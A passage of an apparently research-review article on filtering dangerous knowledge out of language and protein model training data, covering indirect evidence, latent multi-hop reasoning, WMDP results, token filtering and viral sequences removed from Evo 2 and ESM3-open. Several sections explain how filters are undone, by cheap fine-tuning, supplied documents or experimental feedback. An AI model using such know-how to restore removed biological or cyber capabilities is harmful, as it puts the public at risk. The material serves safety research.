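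Dai and colleagues applied the method to five small models trained on 2.4 million sentences. For each phenomenon, they set aside the direct examples and took the 60,000 most influential sentences from the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They trained new models without those sentences. For every phenomenon and in all five models, accuracy fell more than it did when they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, and the largest was 44.

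For the five phenomena with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than deleting 60,000 direct ones. Many direct examples remained, so this does not mean that indirect evidence is generally better. But direct examples were a minority of the most influential sentences in every case, with a median share of 5.7%.

The influential sentences tended to share grammatical structure with the phenomenon, so a search for similar words would have missed most of them. One such sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", seems to help a model choose between "themselves" and "itself" in a much longer sentence where another noun separates the pronoun from the noun it refers to. A classifier that looked for sentences on a particular topic would not flag it.

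The evidence was specific to each phenomenon, which is somewhat encouraging for developers. Deleting the sentences that supported one phenomenon lowered scores on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on the others by only 0.3 points. If indirect evidence for dangerous knowledge were equally specific, a developer could delete it without ruining the model. However, the study measured side effects only on other points of grammar, and its models had just 67 million parameters. Checking the method required training 270 models. The study also did not include a manual check of the influential sentences for direct examples that the filters had missed, so leakage could explain part of the result.

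Other studies found less generalisation. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) tested models on controlled examples of indirect evidence, and Dai and colleagues describe the resulting generalisation as weak. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), deleting direct examples had no consistent effect. Performance fell on some patterns and improved on others, possibly because the deleted sentences were complicated and the simpler remaining text was easier to learn from.

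Even so, grammar is close to the best case for inference, because a rule about plurals helps predict many sentences and the rules of a language share a lot of structure. An isolated laboratory result helps predict few sentences and shares little structure with other facts.

### Facts that stand alone

Facts about particular people and places are much harder to recover. Kandpal and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's accuracy on a trivia question rises with the number of training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. To check that the documents were the cause, they deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a model. Its accuracy on those questions fell, so the remaining text, although vast, did not make up for the missing documents. Filtering out an arbitrary technical detail is probably more like removing trivia than removing grammar.

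Models can even fail to draw a trivial inference from a fact they have learned. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that begins with B. Suppose its training text states that the composer of the *Harbour Suite* is Lena Voss (both invented). The model may be able to name the composer of the *Harbour Suite* but be unable to say what Lena Voss composed. Berglund and colleagues described this failure, known as the reversal curse, in 2023, and Evans calls it a fundamental limitation of out-of-context reasoning. The sentence determines both answers, so the training text contains information that the model cannot use.

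The reversal curse helps a filter slightly, because one leaked sentence may teach a model to answer questions in only one direction. In the functions task of *Connecting the Dots*, however, a model that had learned to predict outputs from inputs could also work out the input from an output. The researchers suggest that it could do this because the functions were simple and it had learned how to invert functions in pretraining. So the curse mostly affects arbitrary links between names, and gives less protection where the model can use a general method to work out the reverse.

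### Combining facts without written steps

Reconstructing a dangerous procedure would normally require combining several facts. Evans illustrates the simplest case by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers immediately has to recall 1989 and then that year's winner, Camilo José Cela, without writing down the year. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues tested a more abstract version in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their models saw $a < b$ and $b < c$ only during training, and then had to judge whether $a < c$. Performance depended on how complex the task was.

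A right answer does not prove that a model combined separate facts, because it may have read the first and last items of the chain in the same document. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions where this might have happened. The shortcut also matters to developers who filter training data, because a document that mentions both items can reveal the answer without explaining any of the steps between them.

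In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts to rule out shortcuts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other had been learned before fine-tuning. By analogy, a model might fail to combine two dangerous facts that slipped past a filter, but might still combine one of them with textbook science. The analogy is loose because facts learned in fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

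Training can teach a model to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps, but this can take a very large number of examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as who instructs whom, and on questions that chained those facts. The models learned two-step questions from 20,000 examples but needed about 200,000 for three-step questions and about 2 million for four-step questions, because each additional step multiplied the number of possible chains by 20. When the researchers allowed only one kind of relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 examples were enough for four-step questions too. Teaching the easier questions first also considerably reduced the number of examples needed, but that number still grew with each step.

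These models had read every individual fact but had too little practice combining them. An ordinary corpus contains many examples of common kinds of chain and far fewer of unusual ones. Yao and colleagues also argue that a model needs more layers for each extra step, because it looks up the facts one after another as the calculation passes through the layers.

Larger models have improved a lot. Around the start of 2026, Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on chains of real facts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died (86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer at once:

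| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini 3 Pro's figures are less certain because users cannot switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the model returned any reasoning with it, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unnoticed. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

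The results for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro depended partly on extra text that had no bearing on the answer. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question in the prompt, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. The extra text lets the model do more computation before it responds. One argument for accepting imperfect filters is that a model forced to derive a fact will leave visible evidence in its written reasoning. These results weaken that argument, because the model may leave no such evidence, at least for short chains.

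The models already had all the facts that these questions use. The improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro therefore shows that models are getting better at combining scattered pieces of dangerous knowledge, but not that they can supply a missing piece.

### Deriving what was never written

Most of these limits matter less when a model can reason in writing. It can recall that Taylor Swift was born in 1989, write the year down, and then answer the rest of the question with a simple lookup. Claude Opus 4.5 also did well without written reasoning when Greenblatt supplied tables of the relevant facts and repeated the problem. It answered all the two- and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Connecting the facts was fairly easy once the model no longer had to recall them from its weights.

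Long chains of inference are still unreliable because each added step is another chance for error. A model can do better by checking its work or by trying several approaches and comparing them. But if a step depends on a missing fact, the model can't complete the chain unless it can derive or guess that fact.

Whether a model can derive an excluded fact depends on the kind of fact. It may be able to estimate the boiling point of a mixture from theory, but it generally can't derive the outcome of an experiment on a particular strain of virus, because that depends on details of the virus that researchers have to observe and can't calculate.

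Suppose a procedure has ten settings with four plausible values each. There are $4^{10}$ combinations, or about a million. If a model can use general science to rule out two values for every setting, $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations remain, but a single guess would still have less than a one in a thousand chance of being right. If someone can test each setting separately, one test distinguishes its two remaining values, so ten tests are enough.

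Feedback therefore matters more than the length of the reasoning. In a biology laboratory, each test may take days and needs equipment, materials and a skilled person. Some outcomes are too noisy for one test to be conclusive. In software, an AI agent can often run a test in seconds and learn from the error message. It can discover facts that were missing from its training data this way, so filtering out those facts offers much less protection in software.

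### Abilities that make a model useful

Critics of filtering often object that a developer cannot remove a model's ability to reconstruct dangerous knowledge without making it much less useful, by removing much of its scientific knowledge or greatly weakening its reasoning. They argue that a model good at chemistry, engineering and problem-solving can apply those skills to a harmful end even if the filter has removed every document about that end. A user can also describe the desired effect as an ordinary technical problem, without naming the forbidden subject.

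The best support for the objection comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company said it had not trained the model specifically for this, and the skills had followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, since a programmer who understands in detail how software works will also see ways it can fail, and finding a flaw is the first step in repairing it. Deleting every document about hacking would leave all the ordinary code from which a model learns how software works and fails.

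Anthropic's account does not establish that a filtered model would have acquired the same skills. Mythos Preview's training text presumably included much writing about security, and general improvements may have helped the model make better use of it. Testing whether the skills depended on that writing would require a second model, trained on the same code without the security material. The case does show that a developer can't assume an ability is absent just because nobody set out to teach it.

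The objection is weaker for dangerous abilities that depend more on precise empirical facts. Someone who understands chemistry in general still has to learn which of many reasonable-looking procedures works, and that knowledge usually comes from failed attempts that are expensive to repeat. A filter can remove such facts while leaving the general science, and a more intelligent model does not recover them by reasoning harder. Rathi's small models, for instance, kept much of their knowledge of biology without recovering the medical knowledge that the filter had removed, although they did not reason at length before answering.

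Both sides are right about part of the problem, and they disagree largely about how much of a given ability is factual knowledge and how much is skill. For biological weapons, the reply seems fairly strong as long as the missing details are absent from the retained text and a user cannot supply them in the prompt. It is weaker where theory predicts the details well, or where a few experiments could resolve the remaining uncertainty. For cybersecurity, it is weak in almost every case, because developers want to keep code in the training data and a model can run its experiments in code.

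A fair test would ask a strong reasoning model trained on filtered text indirectly worded questions about the missing subject, with no limit on its reasoning time. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text would answer the same questions. If the gap between their scores narrowed as both models spent more time reasoning, the filtered model would be deriving some of what it had not read. Questions whose answers depend on a particular experiment would need a separate score because, according to the reply, extra time will not help with them.

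## What filtered language models know and how fast they relearn it

The experiments closest to that test use fairly small models that answer without reasoning at length. O'Brien et al. and Rathi each tested filtered models on the subject filtered out of their training data, then fine-tuned them on it to see how quickly they caught up with unfiltered models.

### A filter in two stages

O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents in two stages. For the first, they had Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 scientific papers from the forget domain and list technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary writing. After pruning, the list had 6,178 terms. Documents with at least two of them went on to the second stage, where a small classifier decided whether to delete them. The researchers trained the classifier on about 198,000 labelled documents. These included forget-domain papers rewritten as lectures, exams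 and articles, so that it would learn to recognise the subject outside scientific journals too.

Looking up words takes almost no computation, and this step alone cleared about 92% of the documents. Even in the version where the classifier reviewed all the rest, filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

The main results come from two filters. The strong filter doesn't use the classifier and deletes every document with at least two listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the main corpus and 9.36% of the more specialised text used at the end of training. The weak filter does the same to the main corpus, but keeps specialised documents that the classifier labels harmless, so it removed only 4.96% of the specialised text. All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same number of tokens. To reach that number, the filtered models were trained on a little of the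 remaining text more than once.

Both filters are broad. On a labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the forget-domain documents, but when the set included ordinary web pages, more than half of the documents it caught were harmless. Its terms include "bioinformatics", "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". The researchers also built a much narrower filter that deleted only documents the classifier scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It removed 0.94% of the main corpus. If the classifier's scores are right, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted from that corpus were outside the forget domain. The strong filter therefore removed a good deal of related science, probably including some of the text from which a model could have inferred the missing facts.

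### What the scores mean

Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on the biology questions in WMDP by always choosing the longest answer. The unfiltered model scored 52.8%, so its raw score is poor evidence of how much biology it knew.

O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the four possible answers without the question, to find out which questions could be answered from the choices alone. These models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three picked the right answer to 405 of the questions, or about 32%. Removing those left 868 harder ones. They also made a completion-style version of the test, in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. A program measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions,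 because some, such as those with "both A and C" among the answers, make no sense in this form.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Questions guessable from the answers | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Completion-style questions | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

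Random guessing would score about 25% on each of these tests. The strong filter removed a little under half of the unfiltered model's margin above chance on the full set of multiple-choice questions, and the whole margin on the completion-style questions. Random guessing on the 1,076 completion-style questions would usually score within 2.6 points of 25%, so both filtered models did about as well as guessing on them.

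The filtered models still beat chance by about nine points on the 868 harder multiple-choice questions. Some of these questions probably still contain clues, because the researchers discarded a question only if all three models had guessed the answer. It also takes less knowledge to recognise an answer than to prefer it without seeing the alternatives. A model with general knowledge of biology might eliminate two of four answers and guess between the other two, and deleting documents cannot prevent this kind of partial inference. The completion-style scores are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the precise facts, but they don't rule out this vaguer knowledge.

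I would not dismiss the guessable questions entirely, though.

One of the questions asks what an influenza enzyme does, and only one of the four answers describes something the virus really does, so a model that knows some virology can choose correctly without seeing the question. The strong filter also lowered the model's score more on these questions (24 points) than on the others (less than 9), which would be odd if they tested only the ability to exploit the multiple-choice format.

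Unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format does not explain the gap between the models either. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on about 99,000 further multiple-choice exercises, after removing any that contained listed terms. Both models gained about two points on the harder questions, and the filtered model stayed about ten points behind.

General ability hardly changed. The average score across four general tests was 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. These averages would reveal serious damage but not a small loss. For one of the tests, predicting the last word of a passage, the paper reports both 47.1% and 51.9% for the unfiltered model. The researchers also left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with the forget domain, so the results give little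 indication of how much a virologist would lose by using a filtered model.

### Answering from a supplied document

To measure how well filtered models use facts supplied in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts of forget-domain papers. They wanted questions that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

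O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them. The small remaining gap may exist because background knowledge improves reading comprehension.

This matters more now that AI agents routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. That is fair for questions like theirs, which a non-expert could answer from one abstract. But a test made up of such questions cannot measure how much a filtered model would help with documents that its user does not understand, or with an answer spread over fifty papers.

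Circuit breaking partly closes this gap. It retrains a finished model so that text from the forget domain disrupts the model's internal processing. Models treated this way did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the best protection, but no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

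A filtered model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights closed. The company could train one filtered model, give vetted biologists access to a database of sensitive papers, and withhold it from everyone else.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents discards unrelated text when only part of each document concerns the forget domain. Rathi and Alec Radford measured this loss in a corpus of educational web pages, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A document classifier flagged 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the words on those pages were medical. A document filter also leaves many scattered medical passages in the corpus, since only 23% of all pages had no medical words.

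Rathi therefore trained a classifier to label individual tokens, and used the labels in two ways. With masking, the medical words stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Rathi trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters using each method, document filtering, and no filtering.

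To compare the methods fairly, Rathi varied how much each one deleted, from 3% to 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. For the same damage to medicine, filtering tokens did less damage to biology. This is a strict test because the two subjects are closely related. Rathi counted human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, and left non-medical genetics and biochemistry in the retain domain.

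The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were not noticeably worse at subjects less related to medicine, although token filtering made them slightly worse at biology. The differences are clearer in their written answers to common health questions. As graded by Claude Sonnet 4, models with token filtering answered correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, while document filtering had a milder effect.

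Some of the filtered models' errors were fluent answers drawn from the text that remained in their training data. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model listed real foodborne bacteria, such as *Salmonella*, that do not cause it. The masked model attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures, apparently because they had learned the word "cold" mainly from text about the weather.

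A developer may also want a filtered model to recognise a dangerous question and refuse it. Rathi trained the models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with removal refused about twice as many health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi suggests that a model can learn to refuse anything made up of words it was never trained on, which is easier than judging whether familiar words are being used for a bad purpose. But such a model cannot easily tell one missing subject from another. Filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at separating neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily have them refuse one and discuss the other.

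### Compute slowdown

Rathi's figures of about 7,000 for removing tokens and 30 for deleting documents are compute slowdowns, measured on medical text in the largest model. A compute slowdown is how many times more compute went into training the filtered model than an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on text from the forget domain. The two models are matched only on this loss, which measures how badly a model predicts that text.

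The calculation starts with a series of unfiltered models of different sizes. Their loss falls as the training computation $C$ grows, roughly as

$$L_b(C) = kC^{-\alpha},$$

where $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from the series. This is a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Suppose a filtered model used computation $C_f$ and reached a loss of $L_f$. An unfiltered model would have reached the same loss with

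$$C_b = \left(\frac{k}{L_f}\right)^{1/\alpha},$$

and the slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b} = \left(\frac{L_f}{L_b(C_f)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

(Rathi's appendix prints the ratio the other way up, so that 7,000 appears as one seven-thousandth.)

In an invented example with $\alpha = 0.05$, an unfiltered model trained with $10^{20}$ operations has a loss of 3.00, and a filtered model trained with the same computation has a loss of 3.78. An unfiltered model would reach a loss of 3.78 with only $10^{18}$ operations, so the slowdown is 100-fold.

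Researchers convert losses this way because raw losses are hard to interpret. As *Beyond Data Filtering* points out, reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than reducing it from 3 to 2. But the conversion turns modest differences in loss into very large multiples, so a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that a model knows one seven-thousandth as much medicine. In the invented example, a loss 26% higher became a factor of 100. With the same $\alpha$, a slowdown of 30 would correspond to a loss about 19% higher, and one of 7,000 to a loss about 56% higher.

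The exact figure of 7,000 is also less certain than it looks, because it apparently comes from extending the line for unfiltered models well below the smallest one in the series. Under the usual rule for dividing computation between model size and data, computation grows with the square of model size, so Rathi's largest model would have used only roughly 900 times as much as the smallest. The figure of 30 is well within that range, and the finding that removing tokens works much better than deleting documents does not depend on the extension.

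### Two ways to measure relearning

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, including the papers that experts had used to write the WMDP questions. This material was about as helpful as it could be, but the filtered models never caught up with the unfiltered one. Models that relied on circuit breaking alone returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training. They also recovered when the researchers fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biology, while the same fine-tuning did nothing for the filtered models.

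Rathi measured relearning by counting how many tokens of medical text a filtered model needed before its prediction loss on such text matched the unfiltered model's. Rathi compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of the forget domain. At 1.8 billion parameters, relearning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

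These results seem to conflict. By Rathi's measure, deleting documents was barely better than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues also deleted documents, but found their models more than ten times as resistant as models with earlier safeguards.

Much of the difference probably comes from what the two tests measure. Prediction loss is an average over every word of a text, and most words in a medical paper are technical vocabulary, stock phrases or common knowledge rather than rare facts. These recur across papers, so a model learns them quickly. The result of one experiment may appear in only one or two papers, and a question about it tests that fact alone.

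A filtered model can even match the unfiltered model's loss without having learned the facts. Fine-tuning on journal articles also teaches it how such articles are written, which the unfiltered model, trained on general web pages, may know less well. In the following invented example, each figure is the filtered model's extra loss compared with the unfiltered model:

| | Medical language | Particular facts | Journal style | Total |
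|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.50 |
| After fine-tuning | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

After fine-tuning, the two models predict medical papers equally well, but the filtered model is as ignorant of the particular facts as before.

The studies differ in other ways that might matter. Medicine is a much broader subject than the stand-in knowledge in WMDP, Rathi's models were smaller, and Rathi tuned the retraining separately for each model. Tracking both loss and answers to factual questions while fine-tuning a single model would show how much of the conflict using different measures explains. For misuse, factual questions seem more relevant, since an attacker needs particular details to be right. Loss is also a useful warning, because a model that has recovered the language of a field is better placed to learn its facts.

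The reason for the slow relearning is also in dispute. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference in relearning speed between the filtered and unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* models could disappear or reverse without any change in what either model knew at the start. Missing information may therefore not be the whole explanation.

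O'Brien and colleagues tried to make relearning harder by teaching a filtered model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the forget-domain papers, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one full of irrelevant school biology. They mixed these documents into the last stage of training. The models relearned slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions, but the false documents often raised their scores on other tests.

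This surprised the researchers, since false statements should not teach a model true ones. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at exploiting clues in the questions. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced inconsistent errors instead of a coherent false picture that a model could come to believe. Actively suppressing a subject during training looks more promising. In *DETER*, a model with a billion parameters needed over 20 times as many tokens to recover its loss on medical text after suppression as after filtering alone.

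### The price of relearning

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone with suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues report that their four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two processors, or about 8.5 processor-hours each. Maiwald and colleagues round this up to 10 and assume a price of $5 per processor-hour, which gives $50. Training one of the models from scratch took more than 15,000 processor-hours.

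The $50 estimate is for the longest run that O'Brien and colleagues tried, after which their filtered models were still behind. Full recovery would presumably cost more, but even ten times as much would be only $500, so the cost of computing will not stop many people.

O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the data to be the obstacle. Producing the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Really dangerous material might be even harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues agree that suitable data may not be available, and add that some people would lack the skill to fine-tune a model.

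This is a reasonable argument about amateurs, but the $200,000 figure probably overstates the barrier. It covers writing test questions in several fields, which a person retraining a model would not need, and the biology documents were already published papers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how much a model learns from it. Their filter might deter someone with little expertise but would not deter a well-funded laboratory with its own specialists.

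Fast relearning also has a legitimate use. A company might want to offer an unrestricted model to vetted customers without training a second one from scratch. Rathi found that filtering has most of its effect early in training. Starting the filter 40% of the way through made it about a tenth as effective. Rathi concludes that a developer could train one filtered model and later add the missing material for trusted users at a reasonable cost, while an outsider would still find this expensive. The developer has an advantage mainly because it kept the documents it filtered out.

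### Larger models

Filtering became more effective as models grew, across the sizes that Rathi tested. Maiwald and colleagues cite a separate study that found the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size, so their results don't show whether the trend holds.

Filtered models still get better at the forget domain as they grow. If a future developer trained a filtered model with $10^{26}$ operations and the slowdown were still 7,000, the model would predict forget-domain text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. That is a little under half of what O'Brien and colleagues used for each of their models, and their unfiltered model had only a modest knowledge of the subject. With a slowdown of 30, the filtered model would match an unfiltered model trained with about 100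 times as much computation as theirs, which could know a great deal. The slowdown has to grow as fast as the computation to hold a model's absolute knowledge down.

Rathi warns that the trend might also reverse if very capable models can learn from the few examples a filter misses or from a handful supplied in the prompt.

There is some evidence that larger models benefit more from low-quality data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filters that select for quality instead of subject. They trained models on a 670-million-token sample of the web, either whole or after applying one of five common filters. The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the whole sample. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained for long enough.

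The researchers then added extra web pages with their words in random order. These pages made a 15-million-parameter model worse, but most mixtures containing them eventually made a 330-million-parameter model better. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and a large enough model can learn from that.

Mohri and colleagues did not test dangerous knowledge, and their models read the same small sample many times. Still, if larger models learn more from fragments, a badly scanned table or a garbled copy of a deleted paper could matter more in a large model than in a small one. Their result also counts against broad filters. A strong filter that deletes eight harmless documents for every dangerous one does little harm while text is plentiful, but each harmless document deleted is a greater loss to a developer who is running out of text.

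Rathi expects that even if the trend reverses, filtering will remain useful to companies that monitor their models' written reasoning. This would not apply to downloaded copies of an open-weight model, which the company cannot monitor.

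## Filtered models of genes and proteins

After deleting a DNA or protein sequence from the training data, researchers can use standard software to measure how similar it is to each remaining sequence. This gives them an approximate list of its proxies, so they can delete the nearest ones too and see what difference that makes. Text is harder to filter this way because, after deleting a document about virology, nobody can list all the remaining documents from which the same facts could be inferred.

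A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of 20. Protein language models learn by filling in gaps. Biohub's *ESM3* describes one such model, which is trained to predict hidden parts of each protein. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, predicts the next letter of a genome from the letters before it, much as a chatbot predicts words.

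Nobody tells these models what any sequence does. But evolution tends to weed out sequences that work badly, so a letter that looks very improbable at some position would probably do damage there. For a mutation from amino acid $a$ to amino acid $b$ at position $i$, researchers compute

$$s = \log p(x_i = b \mid \text{rest of protein}) - \log p(x_i = a \mid \text{rest of protein}),$$

and read a very negative score as a prediction of harm to the protein. They then compare the scores with laboratory experiments that measured the effects of many mutations. The usual yardstick is the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations exactly as the experiment did and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

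### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

These models can both evaluate and design proteins. ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that differs from its closest known relative at 96 of 229 positions. This ability could also help someone alter a virus, and anyone can download Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, so their developers filtered the training data.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that they left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data to avoid spreading the ability to manipulate and design human viruses. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals and plants. The team kept viruses that infect bacteria. The finished model predicted the excluded genomes badly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations in human virus proteins.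 When the team tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. The team also warns that further training for a specific task might get around the filter.

Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. The supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* describes how they collected about four million viral sequences and another 187,000 from organisms on a US government control list, then deleted all training sequences similar enough to any of these, 10.6 million in all. They reasoned that a protein model's performance depends heavily on how many similar sequences it trained on.

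Hayes and colleagues also trained an unfiltered model with the same amount of computation. The filter lowered the average correlation from 0.28 to 0.17 on viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 on other proteins. BLOSUM62, a standard table of how often amino acids replace one another in nature, also scores about 0.17 on the viral proteins, even though it contains no information about any particular protein family. They conclude that the filtered model has essentially no information about how the tested viral families evolved.

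The filter had a much smaller effect on the model's ability to predict the three-dimensional shapes of viral proteins, lowering accuracy only from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is probably because all proteins fold under the same physics, so a model can learn most of what it needs from non-viral proteins.

### Relatives as proxies

Proteins that descend from a common ancestor usually resemble each other, especially at positions where a change would do harm. A protein's relatives are therefore a redundant encoding of information about its sequence and about which mutations it tolerates. Some of a viral protein's relatives are found in other viruses, but others are found outside viruses, because genes have moved between viruses and their hosts. Animal genomes also contain the remains of ancient viruses, which a filter on virus genomes would not remove.

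Even a distant relative of a deleted protein can help a model predict the deleted sequence. Random guessing among 20 amino acids is right 5% of the time. If a model had learned a relative that matched the deleted protein at 30% of positions, and could align the two, copying the relative would be right six times as often.

Maiwald and colleagues tested how much this matters in a study of October 2026. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 49 million sequences, using the design of ESM-2, an earlier model in the same series as ESM3. Besides an unfiltered version, they used four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did:

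| What the filter removes | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and their non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

For the last filter, the researchers counted a protein as a relative if software could match it to a viral protein at 30% or more of its positions, over most of its length. These relatives outnumbered the viral proteins by more than four to one. At the largest model size, the researchers trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

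They tested the models in three ways. In the first test, the models filled in hidden amino acids in 5,161 viral and 3,000 non-viral proteins that they had not trained on. The second used mutation scores from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. The third used a simple formula to predict, from the model's internal activity, which amino acids lie far apart along the chain but touch when the protein folds.

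### Deleting the relatives too

The losses in the following table are averages per amino acid in viral proteins, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Parameters | Extra loss with all viruses removed | Further loss with relatives also removed | Change in mutation correlation with all viruses removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
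| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

An extra loss of 0.173 nats means that the largest model gave the correct amino acid about 16% less probability, in geometric average, than its unfiltered counterpart did. Deleting the relatives as well increased the reduction to about 23%. On non-viral proteins, the loss never changed by more than 0.008 nats, which corresponds to a change in probability of less than 1%.

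The third column of the table directly measures redundant encoding. Removing both the viruses and their relatives made the largest model worse by 0.259 nats, of which 0.086 came from removing the relatives. So when only the viruses were removed, the relatives preserved about a third of what the model would otherwise have lost. They preserved about a fifth at 650 million parameters and about a seventh at 150 million, and they gave the two smallest models no measurable benefit.

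The theory of usable information would predict this. Models of every size had the relatives in their training data, but only the larger ones could make much use of them. The folding test supports this. At 650 million parameters, removing all viruses lowered precision on viral proteins by 1.7 percentage points, and removing the relatives too lowered it by 3.6.

The widest filter also deletes over five times as many sequences as the virus-only filter, and Maiwald and colleagues did not train a model with the same number of sequences removed at random. Some of the extra damage could therefore in principle come from having less data. But a general shortage of data should also have hurt predictions for non-viral proteins, and those hardly got worse.

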